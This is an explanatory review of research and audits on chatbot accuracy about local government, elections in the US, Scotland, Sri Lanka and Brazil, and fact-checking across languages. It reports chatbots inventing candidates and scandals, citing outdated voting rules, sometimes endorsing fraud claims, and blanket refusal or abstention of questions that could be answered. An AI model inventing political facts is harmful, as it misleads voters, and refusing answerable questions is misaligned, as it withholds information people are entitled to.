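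The benchmark has no matching set of national questions, so it cannot show that local questions are harder than national ones. Some of its numbers would be obscure for any place, such as the share of a county's cropland that farmers fertilised in 2022. Gao and colleagues still conclude that the design of current models is poorly suited to local reasoning. They point out that size made little difference among Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 27.5% on non-numerical questions, and one with 235 billion scored 27.3%. But missing knowledge would explain most of the low scores just as well. Some of the Reddit questions may also concern events after the older models' training cutoffs.

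GPT-4o abstained far more often in Yao and colleagues' study than in Gao and colleagues', though both tested the same August 2024 version. Gao and colleagues' prompts allowed it to express uncertainty, but it answered 99.6% of the non-numerical questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. When Yao and colleagues asked it to verify local claims, it abstained on at least 61% of them. Asking whether a claim is accurate may prompt more caution than asking for a fact, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. Whatever the reason, a model that is cautious in one kind of test will not necessarily be cautious in another.

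Accuracy also varies between places within a country. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested models on more than 12,000 questions from the same three types of source. Models did better for urban areas than for rural ones on news questions, but worse on social media questions. The researchers attribute the social media result to slang and more complicated conversations. More text about a place therefore does not always make questions about it easier. The news result is more relevant to council votes, and it fits the idea that thin reporting leaves models with fewer facts.

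### The same legal problem in different places

A fair comparison between places needs questions of similar difficulty. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit, such as a landlord's failure to return a deposit, and removed any clues to their location. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to identify and summarise the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers compared the 900 responses with the laws themselves.

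The responses contained errors in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were small, such as a citation to the wrong subsection. For major errors alone, the rates were 24%, 37% and 46%. The models were about twice as likely to make a major error about the law in Sydney as about the law in Los Angeles, although both are large English-speaking cities.

In Sydney, responses that cited state law also contained errors more often than those that cited national law. Errors appeared in 39% of responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, and in all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. Part of this difference is explained by housing questions being harder than employment questions everywhere. But the gap between the two subjects was 37 points in Sydney, compared with 12 in Los Angeles and 13 in London.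 The extra 25 points or so are consistent with models being less accurate on state law, though each figure is based on only 75 responses.

Curran and colleagues also asked each question ten times. The more often a model repeated the same answer, the less likely that answer was to contain an error (a rank correlation of −0.89). Developers could therefore make models abstain more often when their answers vary. That would help less with a rumour like the Hale story, which a model might accept consistently because the names fit together.

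### Evidence from 2026 models

The gap between local and national knowledge persists in newer models, even with web search, but it is smaller and varies widely between models. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia to write 4,097 multiple-choice questions about matters such as fees, deadlines and eligibility for services. For each question, a model must choose all the correct answers, and no others, from eight options. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

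Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models did about as well on local questions as on federal ones because they searched more often when the question was local. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on at least 99% of questions at every level and still had the largest drop, so frequent searching alone does not prevent a drop. GPT-5.4 might also have done better on federal questions if it had searched on more of them.

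To find out why answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues gave each model the correct government page and asked again. At least 95% of the failures disappeared. In 34.5% of the original failures, the models had not searched, and in another 37.6% they had searched but not found the right page. The researchers attribute these failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in the models' knowledge, but both contributed, because a model that knew the answer would not have needed the page. The result suggests that models rarely misunderstand a local fact when they are given the page that contains it. However, Liu and colleagues designed every question to be answerable from a single page, so their test requires less inference than checking the Hale claim would.

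The questions are also about public services, not political falsehoods. Apart from audits of voting information, no 2026 study seems to have measured accuracy on a balanced set of true and false claims about councils, mayors or state legislators. The closest evidence comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, which reported in August 2026 on a trial with Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. Its staff asked the models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

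Several of the errors concerned local government. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named City of York Council as the source of statements that flag displays had caused distress. Grok described a video of an Indian community event in Blackburn as a city council meeting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as a notorious 2020 meeting of Handforth Parish Council. Grok also described a Manchester City Council lease notice as evidence of early preparations for what became "Number 10 North". It corrected that answer after Full Fact published its article.

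In the Manchester case, the same model judged the same claim before and after a rebuttal appeared, though it probably found the rebuttal through search rather than learning it in training. This is only one case, and without a similar unrebutted claim for comparison, other new information could explain the change. Rebuttals also did not always correct the models' answers, as two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after the fact-check was online.

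Full Fact counted errors but did not report how many questions it asked, so its results give no error rate and no comparison between local and national claims. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were already online, so the retest provides little evidence of how the models would have handled the claims before anyone had rebutted them.

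## How accurate are chatbots on local and smaller-country elections?

Think tanks, campaign groups and journalists now test chatbots before many elections, so there is more evidence about elections than about ordinary council business. Audits since 2025 have found error rates from zero to more than a third of answers. Much of that variation comes from how hard the questions were and what graders counted as an error.

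The errors also differ in kind. Suppose someone in Tarnbridge asks a chatbot about the next council election. The chatbot might give an outdated registration deadline. It might invent facts about candidates, for example by naming someone who isn't standing or describing an expenses scandal that never happened. Or, if the user asks why Councillor Hale voted to close the library, it might accept the false claim in the question and suggest reasons, even though Hale had left the council before the vote. Only this last kind of error is direct evidence of how well a chatbot resists misinformation, and most audits concentrate on the other two.

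### Outdated procedures

The most detailed recent audit of US chatbot answers is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism. It tested six models in June 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark). Each model answered 20 questions about each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, for a total of 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 of the questions were ordinary, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot. Another model flagged possible mistakes in the replies to these, and seven analysts then graded the replies against answers the team had compiled from official sources.

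In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, 6% were out of date and 6% were wrong in some other way. Most of the rest had the core answer right but left out something a voter would need. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini at 84%. The other four scored between 61% and 66%.

Many errors came from laws that had changed. Arizona sets a deadline for voters to fix a postal ballot signature that doesn't match the one on file. Every model except Gemini said the deadline was five business days after the election, but a temporary law had made it five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. In Minnesota, models often cited a rule about who may witness an absentee ballot, which the state had dropped in 2024. These changes were about two years old, so training cutoffs probably don't fully explain the errors. There is probably still more text online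 about the old rules than the new ones.

In De la Fuente and colleagues' comparison of states, no model scored above 70% in Arizona, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart, which suggests that current information was hard for any of them to find. In Ohio the scores ran from 30% to 83%, so the information was available and some models used it much better than others. These state scores appear to rest on about 30 answers per model, so one answer changes a score by around three points.

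Chatbots sometimes omitted information that they were clearly able to give. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits of an ID number on the ballot, but in 2026 a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. Of 12 responses to a direct question about this rule, 10 explained the exception. Of 36 responses to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the exception. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is unlikely to ask the direct question.

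In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete replies fell from 71% to 55%, and the share that was outdated or wrong rose from 12% to 18%. About two-thirds of the decline came from incomplete or unclear answers. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the models mostly left out information they had, but differences in searching may also have contributed. Overall, only a third of replies that cited no sources were complete, and in Spanish less than a tenth were.

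### Invented facts about candidates

Candidates are harder to keep track of than procedures, because they change at every election and from one district to the next. Chatbots handled this badly before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the first in almost seven years. For *Biased by Design?* (2025), Democracy Reporting International put 18 questions to ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek in English, Tamil and Sinhala between 4 and 7 April 2025. It graded each answer to the 16 questions about the electoral process as correct, partially correct, false or misleading, or no information.

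| Chatbot | Correct | False or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 77.1% | 10.4% |
| Copilot | 70.8% | 16.7% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 68.8% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek | 56.2% | 35.4% |

All four chatbots failed when asked for the main candidates. ChatGPT wrote about presidential candidates, and DeepSeek listed presidential and parliamentary ones as though they were standing in 2025. The Election Commission's website had no current list at the time, so the models seem to have used names from earlier elections. The question made the task harder because it asked about "the Sri Lankan election in 2025" without mentioning councils, and it isn't obvious who the main candidates are when every council in a country votes on the same day. Even so, a good answer would have explained that these were local elections and that no official list was available.

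The chatbots answered correctly 71.9% of the time in Sinhala, 68.8% in English and 64.1% in Tamil. Sinhala's lead over English is surprising because it has far less text online. Democracy Reporting International calls the differences a clear linguistic inequality, but each language had only 64 graded answers, so the best and worst languages differ by five answers. A more convincing sign of a problem in Tamil is that all four chatbots advised voters to register at regional offices, which was not possible for these elections.

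After an earlier test in ten European languages, Democracy Reporting International warned that chatbots tend to make things up when there are few sources online. Constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election are a good test of this. On 27 March, about six weeks before the vote, the British think tank Demos asked five services about 75 questions each on three real constituencies: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. Its report, *Electoral Hallucinations*, found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* reports that 55.6% were entirely accurate, 25.3% partly accurate and 8.75% entirely inaccurate. Replika made errors in 56.4% of its answers and ChatGPT in 46.2%.

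The errors listed by Local Government Lawyer include the wrong election date, wrong advice about voter ID, a candidate who did not exist, and two invented scandals, one about expenses and one about nepotism. Such inventions may have been rare, but they could do lasting harm because nobody has yet rebutted a story that a chatbot has just made up. If a user posts it online, other models may later have to judge it with few rebuttals to draw on. The BBC also found inaccurate and confusing answers from several chatbots before the Scottish and Welsh elections, according to the campaign group CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026).

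In Brazil, the corporate accountability group Ekō created three voter profiles with different politics and asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions for each profile between 24 June and 1 July 2026. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) describes two false answers from Meta AI. The first was that the former president Jair Bolsonaro had not been convicted and jailed over the attempted coup. The second was that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had confirmed payments between his son Flávio, a presidential candidate, and the banker Daniel Vorcaro. That inquiry had ended months before the two men's relationship became public.

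The second answer, like the Hale story, can be refuted using two dates. Ekō's test cannot show whether Meta AI's error came from missing knowledge or a failed inference. Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that a separate trial by the newspaper Correio Braziliense also found differences between the platforms.

Citing sources did not prevent chatbots from inventing information. In March 2026, ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* found that Perplexity cited sources in 92% of its answers about the Brazilian election but also had the highest rate of invented information, at 15%. One of its answers was that Brazil would hold no presidential election in 2026. DeepSeek named a civil-society organisation, Frente pela Vida, as a presidential candidate.

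### False claims in the question

De la Fuente and colleagues' remaining five questions for each state were leading, such as why Colorado was "against cleaning its voter rolls" and whether Dominion machines switched votes in Ohio in 2020. Another model graded the 600 replies, and analysts checked 5% of them by hand. The six models refuted the claim in 91% of the English replies and 89% of the Spanish ones. They endorsed it in 4 of the 300 English replies and 7 of the 300 Spanish ones, and nearly all the others took no clear position. Gemini and Muse Spark hedged most often, in 18% and 22% of their English replies, respectively.

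The models were 16 points less accurate in Spanish on voting procedures, but only about two points less accurate on these claims. One plausible reason is that a model can reject a famous fraud claim by recalling its rebuttals, but needs the current rule to give a correct deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why all six models did better on specific claims about past fraud than on vaguer worries about ballot harvesting (third parties collecting and returning ballots), voting-machine security or noncitizen voting. They attribute the difference to the extensive media coverage and fact-checking of the past claims.

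However, vague claims are also harder to refute because they are often partly true or impossible to settle. When a North Carolina question raised ballot harvesting, for example, Grok was the only model to refute the claim. One of the state's prompts began by stating that illegal ballot harvesting took place in its 9th congressional district in 2018, which is true. Officials threw out the result and ordered a new election. Another prompt asked how many other elections harvesting "could have" influenced without anyone knowing. A careful model might reasonably avoid flatly denying the claim in either prompt. The audit also had no matching set of leading questions built on true claims, so it could not detect whether a model rejected claims indiscriminately.

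These were statewide controversies, and the researchers warn against extending the result to emerging, obscure or very local claims. Their caution comes partly from ISD's earlier work on data voids, topics with little reliable information online. The researchers recommend that developers test models on claims that nobody has yet fact-checked. A claim about why Hale voted to close the library would be one example.

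Results from Brazil are less reassuring, even for well-known claims. Mori's *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo* (2026) reported that the research centre InternetLab concluded in September 2026 that AI tools had reinforced distrust in the electoral system. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots mostly got the election facts right but still cast doubt on the country's voting machines. Brazilian fact-checkers have answered claims about those machines for years, so a shortage of rebuttals probably isn't the cause. The country's electoral court, however, saw little reason to worry.

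### Why the error rates differ so much

Two audits in early 2026 reached very different results. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February and found no factual errors (*AI and Elections*, 2026). Demos tested ChatGPT in late March and found errors in nearly half its answers.

| Audit | Date | Answers | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy Reporting International, Sri Lanka | April 2025 | 192 | 20% |
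| States United, six US states | September–October 2025 | 497 | 7–8% |
| States United, three US states | January–February 2026 | 402 | 0% |
| Demos, three Scottish constituencies | March 2026 | about 375 | 34% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, ten US states | June 2026 | 900 in English | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, ten US states | June 2026 | 900 in Spanish | 18% |

Chatbots may well be more accurate on American states than on Scottish constituencies, but States United's results are weak evidence of this because it mostly asked easier questions, such as when a state's general election would take place. It also counted answers that omitted declared candidates as incomplete, not as errors. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists in 88.9% of its answers about candidates for governor. The difficulty of the questions matters within a single state too. Arizona had no errors in States United's second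 round, but was one of the worst states in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, which asked about things like mismatched signatures.

Failure rates are much higher when failure is defined more broadly. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

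None of these audits asked the same models matched questions about a local and a national election. For Scotland, the nearest national counterpart is the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, which used 100 questions about the 2024 UK general election. Its models were two years older, and some of its questions came from fact-checkers, so the claims in them had already been rebutted. Comparing its results with Demos's would therefore not isolate the effect of locality.

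Small samples make the rankings of individual chatbots unreliable. In Sri Lanka, Gemini gave five false or misleading answers out of 48 and Copilot gave eight, and each chatbot's 48 answers came from 16 questions asked in three languages. Demos tested on a single day. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, although they warn that a model can give a materially different answer the next time. They also chose states partly for recent legal changes and past controversies, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average.

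Several of the organisations want AI companies to change their practices, which may have influenced the questions they chose and the examples they published. Ekō campaigns against corporate misconduct. States United wants chatbots to send voters to official websites, and treats this as the most important measure of how useful an answer is. Democracy Reporting International has long argued that chatbots should refuse questions about elections. Its grading scale nevertheless gives a refusal 0 points and a false answer 1, though its published percentages report the two separately. These aims are no reason to doubt the individual errors, most of which anyone can check against official sources.

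How researchers access a model may matter more. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through developer interfaces, which can lack the instructions and election safeguards of the consumer products. They collected Muse Spark's answers by hand from Meta's chatbot and caution that these results are not directly comparable with the others.

### Have the answers improved?

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. A third of the answers, collected from 21 August to 2 October, contained factual errors. AlgorithmWatch's follow-up on the 2024 German state elections, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, credits the group's research with making the German-language safeguards in Copilot, Bing Chat's successor, substantially more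 reliable. Limited access to data greatly restricted the group's work on other chatbots.

Some of the improvement in this period came from chatbots refusing to answer. Democracy Reporting International found in earlier studies that Gemini and Copilot reliably refused questions about elections, but by its Sri Lankan test, neither refused any question about the electoral process. A policy of refusing can reduce the number of wrong answers without making the model better at judging claims, and the company can reverse it at any time.

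States United has the clearest evidence that chatbots' answers have improved. It found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in September and October 2025, but none a few months later. The second round repeated all three questions from the first, about registering to vote and the dates of the primary and general elections, so easier questions alone cannot explain the drop. However, the second round covered only three of the original six states.

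Google also changed its format during the second round, often replacing its written summaries with lists of links from about 2 February. These lists contain no factual claims, so they cannot include a wrong date. All 79 answers collected from an account with a history of reading election-sceptic websites were lists of links. The evidence of improvement is therefore stronger for ChatGPT, which continued to write full answers.

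Later tests with harder questions still found faults. In late March, Demos found errors in nearly half of ChatGPT's answers. In June, about 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers to the ordinary questions from de la Fuente and colleagues were incomplete, out of date or wrong. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now had American voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local officials. Audits from earlier in the year would have missed this change, and tests through a developer interface may miss it too.

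Such a partnership should reduce outdated answers about deadlines and registration in the United States, but it offers nothing to a voter in Sri Lanka and wouldn't help a model judge a rumour about a councillor anywhere. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that these partnerships prioritise major national elections over local and off-year ones.

### Controlling what the model reads

A live audit usually cannot show why an answer was wrong. The models that gave Arizona's old deadline may have retrieved only outdated pages, or retrieved the new rule but not used it. Tests of political advice have the same problem. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini did not reliably match voters' beliefs to parties before Hungary's 2026 election. The models may have lacked the parties' positions or compared them badly with the voters' beliefs.

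Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, dealt with this by supplying the evidence themselves. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on particular policies at the 2025 German and Dutch national elections. The evidence came from two official voting guides, *Wahl-O-Mat* and *StemWijzer*, in which parties explain their positions. They write the task as

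*T*(*p*, *s* | *C*) → position,

where *p* is the party, *s* the policy statement and *C* the text that the model receives. Keeping the party and the policy the same, they changed only the text. These are the average scores for Germany:

| Text supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| The party's explanation, in standardised form | 97% |
| The explanation among four similar but irrelevant passages | within 1 point of 97% |
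| The position of an ideologically distant party, under this party's name | within 1 point of 97% |
| No explanation | 86% |
| A version that leaves the position unclear | 85% |
| The explanation plus a conflicting passage | 80% |

The scores measure how well a model handles the text. Three smaller models graded each reply by answering yes-or-no questions about its faithfulness to the text (*F*), its impartiality (*I*) and whether its certainty suited the evidence (*E*). The score for each condition is (*F* + *I* + *E*) / 3. An overall index is the geometric mean across conditions, which penalises a model for doing badly in any one. Claude scored 91.8%, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%.

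When no explanation was supplied, GPT-5.4 always abstained. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. *Polistemics* penalizes them for this, although 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. These were well-known national parties, and accuracy would probably be much lower for town council candidates, about whom a model has learned little or nothing.

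When texts were unclear or conflicting, the models often failed to mention that the evidence was inconclusive. Only 61% of replies to vague texts passed the check for acknowledging the text's limits. In the German tests, but not the Dutch ones, GPT-5.4 and Qwen frequently adopted whichever of two conflicting passages came first. A live audit would have recorded some of these replies as correct, since the first passage usually gave the party's real position. When passages conflicted, Claude tended to mention both without fully covering either.

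The models scored high on the swapped positions because they usually repeated faithfully the false account they were given of what a party stood for, and the benchmark counts this as success. This makes sense for testing whether a model sticks to its evidence. But if the swapped passage were a fabricated web page, the same behaviour would spread misinformation about the party. Someone who wanted to test whether models recognise false claims could reuse these texts and give credit only when the model noticed that the position didn't fit the party.

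Peters and colleagues also looked for differences between parties. When the evidence was clear, scores for the German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%, but the gaps widened when evidence was missing or inconclusive. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, models typically merged conflicting passages into a single position. The researchers suggest that models may miss such conflicts when they have weak expectations about a party. That would be worrying for local politics, where nearly every name is unfamiliar. But models also handled conflicting evidence poorly for the CDU/CSU, which are among Germany's best-known parties, and the BSW results cover only 17 of the 38 policy statements. Having the models reply in English changed little, except that it reduced differences in how much they softened each party's rhetoric.

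No human checked the judges' scores, and the test covers only two well-documented national elections. The method would be easy to apply to smaller elections, because the researcher supplies the evidence instead of relying on a search engine to find it. For example, a researcher could give a model the same two passages about a departure and a later vote, once with a famous senator's name and once with Hale's. If the model drew the right conclusion only for the senator, missing evidence could not be the reason.

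## Does accuracy fall on fact-checks from other regions and languages?

Archives of published fact-checks let researchers test models in dozens of languages, far more than any of the election audits covered. But these archives include a false claim only if somebody rebutted it, so the Hale story would never appear in one. They can still show how models' accuracy differs between claims with few rebuttals and claims with many, because a fact-check in Hindi or Sinhala has probably been copied and retold online less than one about Barack Obama.

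Models released up to 2024 were somewhat less accurate on claims from poorer countries and in some languages other than English. The larger models also gave far fewer verdicts on these claims, which accounts for most of the change in their results.

### Nine models and 47 languages

Qazi and colleagues used Google's search tool for fact-checks to collect 302,288 claims that 250 organisations had checked. They removed 60,741 duplicates, then dropped every claim with an intermediate rating such as "misleading" or "lacks context", because organisations use those ratings differently. Since nine in ten of the remaining claims were false, they drew a more balanced test set of 5,000, with 2,967 false claims and 2,033 true ones. These claims were checked by 174 organisations and date from March 2009 to June 2023.

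The nine models were three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. None could search the web. Three of the four prompts added a question such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. The fourth, in English, told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer "true" or "false" only when absolutely certain. The researchers gave o1-preview only the fourth prompt to save money.

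They compared the four languages with the most claims. Counts in the paper's appendix give these certainty rates for the three short questions:

| Language | Claims | Eight models together | GPT-4o | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,769 | 67% | 57% | 79% |
| Portuguese | 734 | 58% | 41% | 82% |
| Spanish | 525 | 46% | 32% | 68% |
| Hindi | 399 | 30% | 30% | 45% |

The models gave verdicts on Hindi claims less than half as often as on English ones. Selective accuracy, which counts only the claims that got a verdict, was up to 4.3% lower on Portuguese and Hindi claims than on English ones, a small but statistically significant difference. This difference may understate the difficulty of Hindi if the 30% of Hindi claims that got verdicts were the easier ones.

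The pattern was similar for regions. Two annotators assigned each claim to the "Global North" or "Global South" from the places it mentioned or, failing that, from the home country of the fact-checker. They set aside 663 claims that fitted neither. The division is crude (in one of the paper's examples, Russia counts as North and Ukraine as South), but the researchers did draw 1,000 claims from each region with true and false in balance. These are the numbers of definite verdicts:

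| Model | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 509 | 224 |
| GPT-4 | 482 | 205 |
| GPT-3.5 | 509 | 272 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 721 | 501 |
| Llama-2-70B | 800 | 598 |
| o1-preview | 781 | 636 |
| Llama-2-13B | 961 | 874 |
| Llama-2-7B | 958 | 872 |
| Mistral-7B | 984 | 979 |

In the paper's text, the certainty rate falls by 22.0% to 28.4% for the first five models. These must be percentage points, because GPT-4o's drop from 509 verdicts to 224 is a relative fall of 56%. The counts do not match the text exactly and imply, for example, a fall of 20 points for Llama-2-70B.

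Selective accuracy fell by 6.2% to 12.1% for Mixtral-8x7B, o1-preview and the three Llama models. For GPT-4o it fell by 3.9%, which could be due to chance.

To see how much of the change is abstention, it helps to write

share of all claims judged correctly = certainty rate × selective accuracy.

GPT-4o's certainty rate fell by more than half from Northern to Southern claims, while its selective accuracy fell by about 4%, so abstention explains nearly all of its shortfall in correct verdicts. It also gave fewer wrong verdicts on Southern claims. The two smaller Llama models answered Southern claims almost as often as Northern ones but less accurately, so they gave more wrong verdicts.

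Some of the abstentions may reflect missing knowledge. When asked whether Muslims had attacked Hindus in Sonia Vihar, a neighbourhood of Delhi, Llama-2-70B replied that it knew of no credible reports, and the annotators counted this reply as an abstention.

Missing knowledge can't fully explain GPT-4o's results. GPT-4o and o1-preview have the same stated training cutoff, October 2023, yet o1-preview gave almost three times as many verdicts on Southern claims. Even if only two-thirds of those were right, o1-preview would have judged 424 claims correctly, compared with at most 224 for GPT-4o. Some of the extra correct verdicts could be lucky guesses, but o1-preview's selective accuracy across the whole test set was 84%, much better than guessing. So GPT-4o probably abstained on many claims that a similarly informed model could judge after reasoning about them. The regional comparison also seems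 to have used the fact-checker prompt, which required absolute certainty, and GPT-4o might have given more verdicts with a less strict prompt.

### Claims newer than the training data

The main test set ends in June 2023, before the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and o1-preview, so both models could have been trained on many of its fact-checks. To remove that advantage, Qazi and colleagues collected 2,112 claims from after November 2023 and compared them with 2,424 from before September 2021. Selective accuracy was lower on the newer claims. The larger models also gave more wrong verdicts on them, and the researchers conclude that these models rely more on their training data. The smaller models were more cautious on the newer claims and gave fewer wrong verdicts.

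Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite in a much larger collection of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-3.5 was right on 66.1% of claims dated before its cutoff and 79.8% of those dated after it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6% and 80.5%. The researchers then gathered 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, and GPT-4o picked out 1,970 as being about events after its cutoff. It gave a verdict on 917 of these, and 83.5% of the verdicts were right.

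Saju and colleagues suggest that developers may go on adding data after the official cutoff, which would help to explain this high score. They also suggest that the models may judge claims by their wording, such as how formal or detailed they sound. If so, the models did well without recalling a rebuttal or tracking whether the claims were true, and they would wrongly reject a true report written in the style of a rumour.

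The two studies may also disagree because neither kept the mix of claims constant. In Qazi and colleagues' comparison, the share of false claims dropped from 57% before the cutoff to 50% after it, which would lower the accuracy of a model that leans towards "false". Saju and colleagues used whatever claims the fact-checkers had published, including half-true ones, which GPT-3.5 classified less accurately than plainly false ones. Fewer half-true ratings in later years would therefore have raised the later scores.

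### Rankings that contradict each other

Saju and colleagues allowed their five models to answer "no verdict". GPT-4o gave that answer for 43% of claims yet scored 73% accuracy, so the accuracy figures appear to exclude those answers.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% |
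| Mixtral-8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% |

GPT-4o was again accurate but often abstained. Models that abstained more were not always more accurate, since the larger Llama model abstained more than the smaller one and was still wrong more often.

The researchers looked at individual languages most closely for GPT-3.5, which made the most errors in Serbian (49.9%), Arabic (46%) and Polish (41.9%), and the fewest in Dutch (12.5%) and German (17.1%). The results for German and Serbian fit the idea that models do better in languages with more text. *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, reached the same general conclusion from 4,500 claims in nine languages. Further training narrowed the differences, most clearly when the models rated how much a claim deserved checking, a different task from deciding whether it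 is true.

In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse order for Polish and German. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B on X-Fact, a public archive of fact-checks in 25 languages. With extra training, Qwen scored about 0.31 in both Polish and Indonesian, which has fewer resources than Polish or German. Scores for German ranged from about 0.12 to 0.25 across the models and set-ups, and scores for Spanish were similar. Scores for Arabic and Georgian were all below 0.13. The highest score was 0.34 for Norwegian, which was not included in the extra training.

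This conflict is surprising because Saju and colleagues built their collection on X-Fact too, so the claims overlap. Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024) also used X-Fact, in 15 languages, and found that accuracy was significantly lower in low-resource ones. Shcharbakova and colleagues think official support for a language is a better guide to accuracy than the amount of text in it. Qwen's developer lists Polish and Indonesian as supported languages. The models in Shcharbakova's study also did better in languages written in the Latin alphabet.

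Some of the disagreement comes from the task. Shcharbakova and colleagues supplied evidence with each claim and asked for one of seven labels, from "true" through "partly true/misleading" to "complicated", where Saju and colleagues asked for "true" or "false" from memory. They also scored the models by macro-F1. For a single label, let *P* be the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, and *R* the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. Then

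F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

That makes the score sensitive to how a country's fact-checkers label claims. If a model answers "false" to every claim in a language where 80% of claims are false, its F1 is 0.89 for "false" and zero for every other label. The average is 0.44 if the fact-checkers use only two labels and 0.13 if they use all seven. That difference is larger than the one between Polish and German, and it has nothing to do with how well the model knows the language. Real models do this to a lesser degree. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that models strongly favoured frequent labels when the data were unbalanced.

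A model can also score low because it answers in the wrong form. The instructions asked for an English label, but after the extra training Mistral Nemo gave no valid label for 20% of claims in the 13 languages it had trained on. It often replied in Arabic, Tamil or Hindi when the claim was in that language. Such a reply may have contained the right verdict, but the researchers could not count it.

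### What changes along with the language

Each country's fact-checkers choose their own claims, so claims in different languages also differ in subject, as two of Saju and colleagues' examples show. The German claim, that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory, was false, and all five models rejected it. The Serbian claim, that farm exports in the first months of 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier, was true, but only Mixtral accepted it. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model called it false, and the other two gave no verdict.

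The main difference between the German and Serbian claims is how widely each subject has been covered, although German also has more text than Serbian. People all over the world have rebutted the HIV story, while few outside Serbia have written about the country's farm exports in early 2011. An English speaker who put both claims to a model in English would probably see much the same result. Studies that translate one claim into several languages can test this directly.

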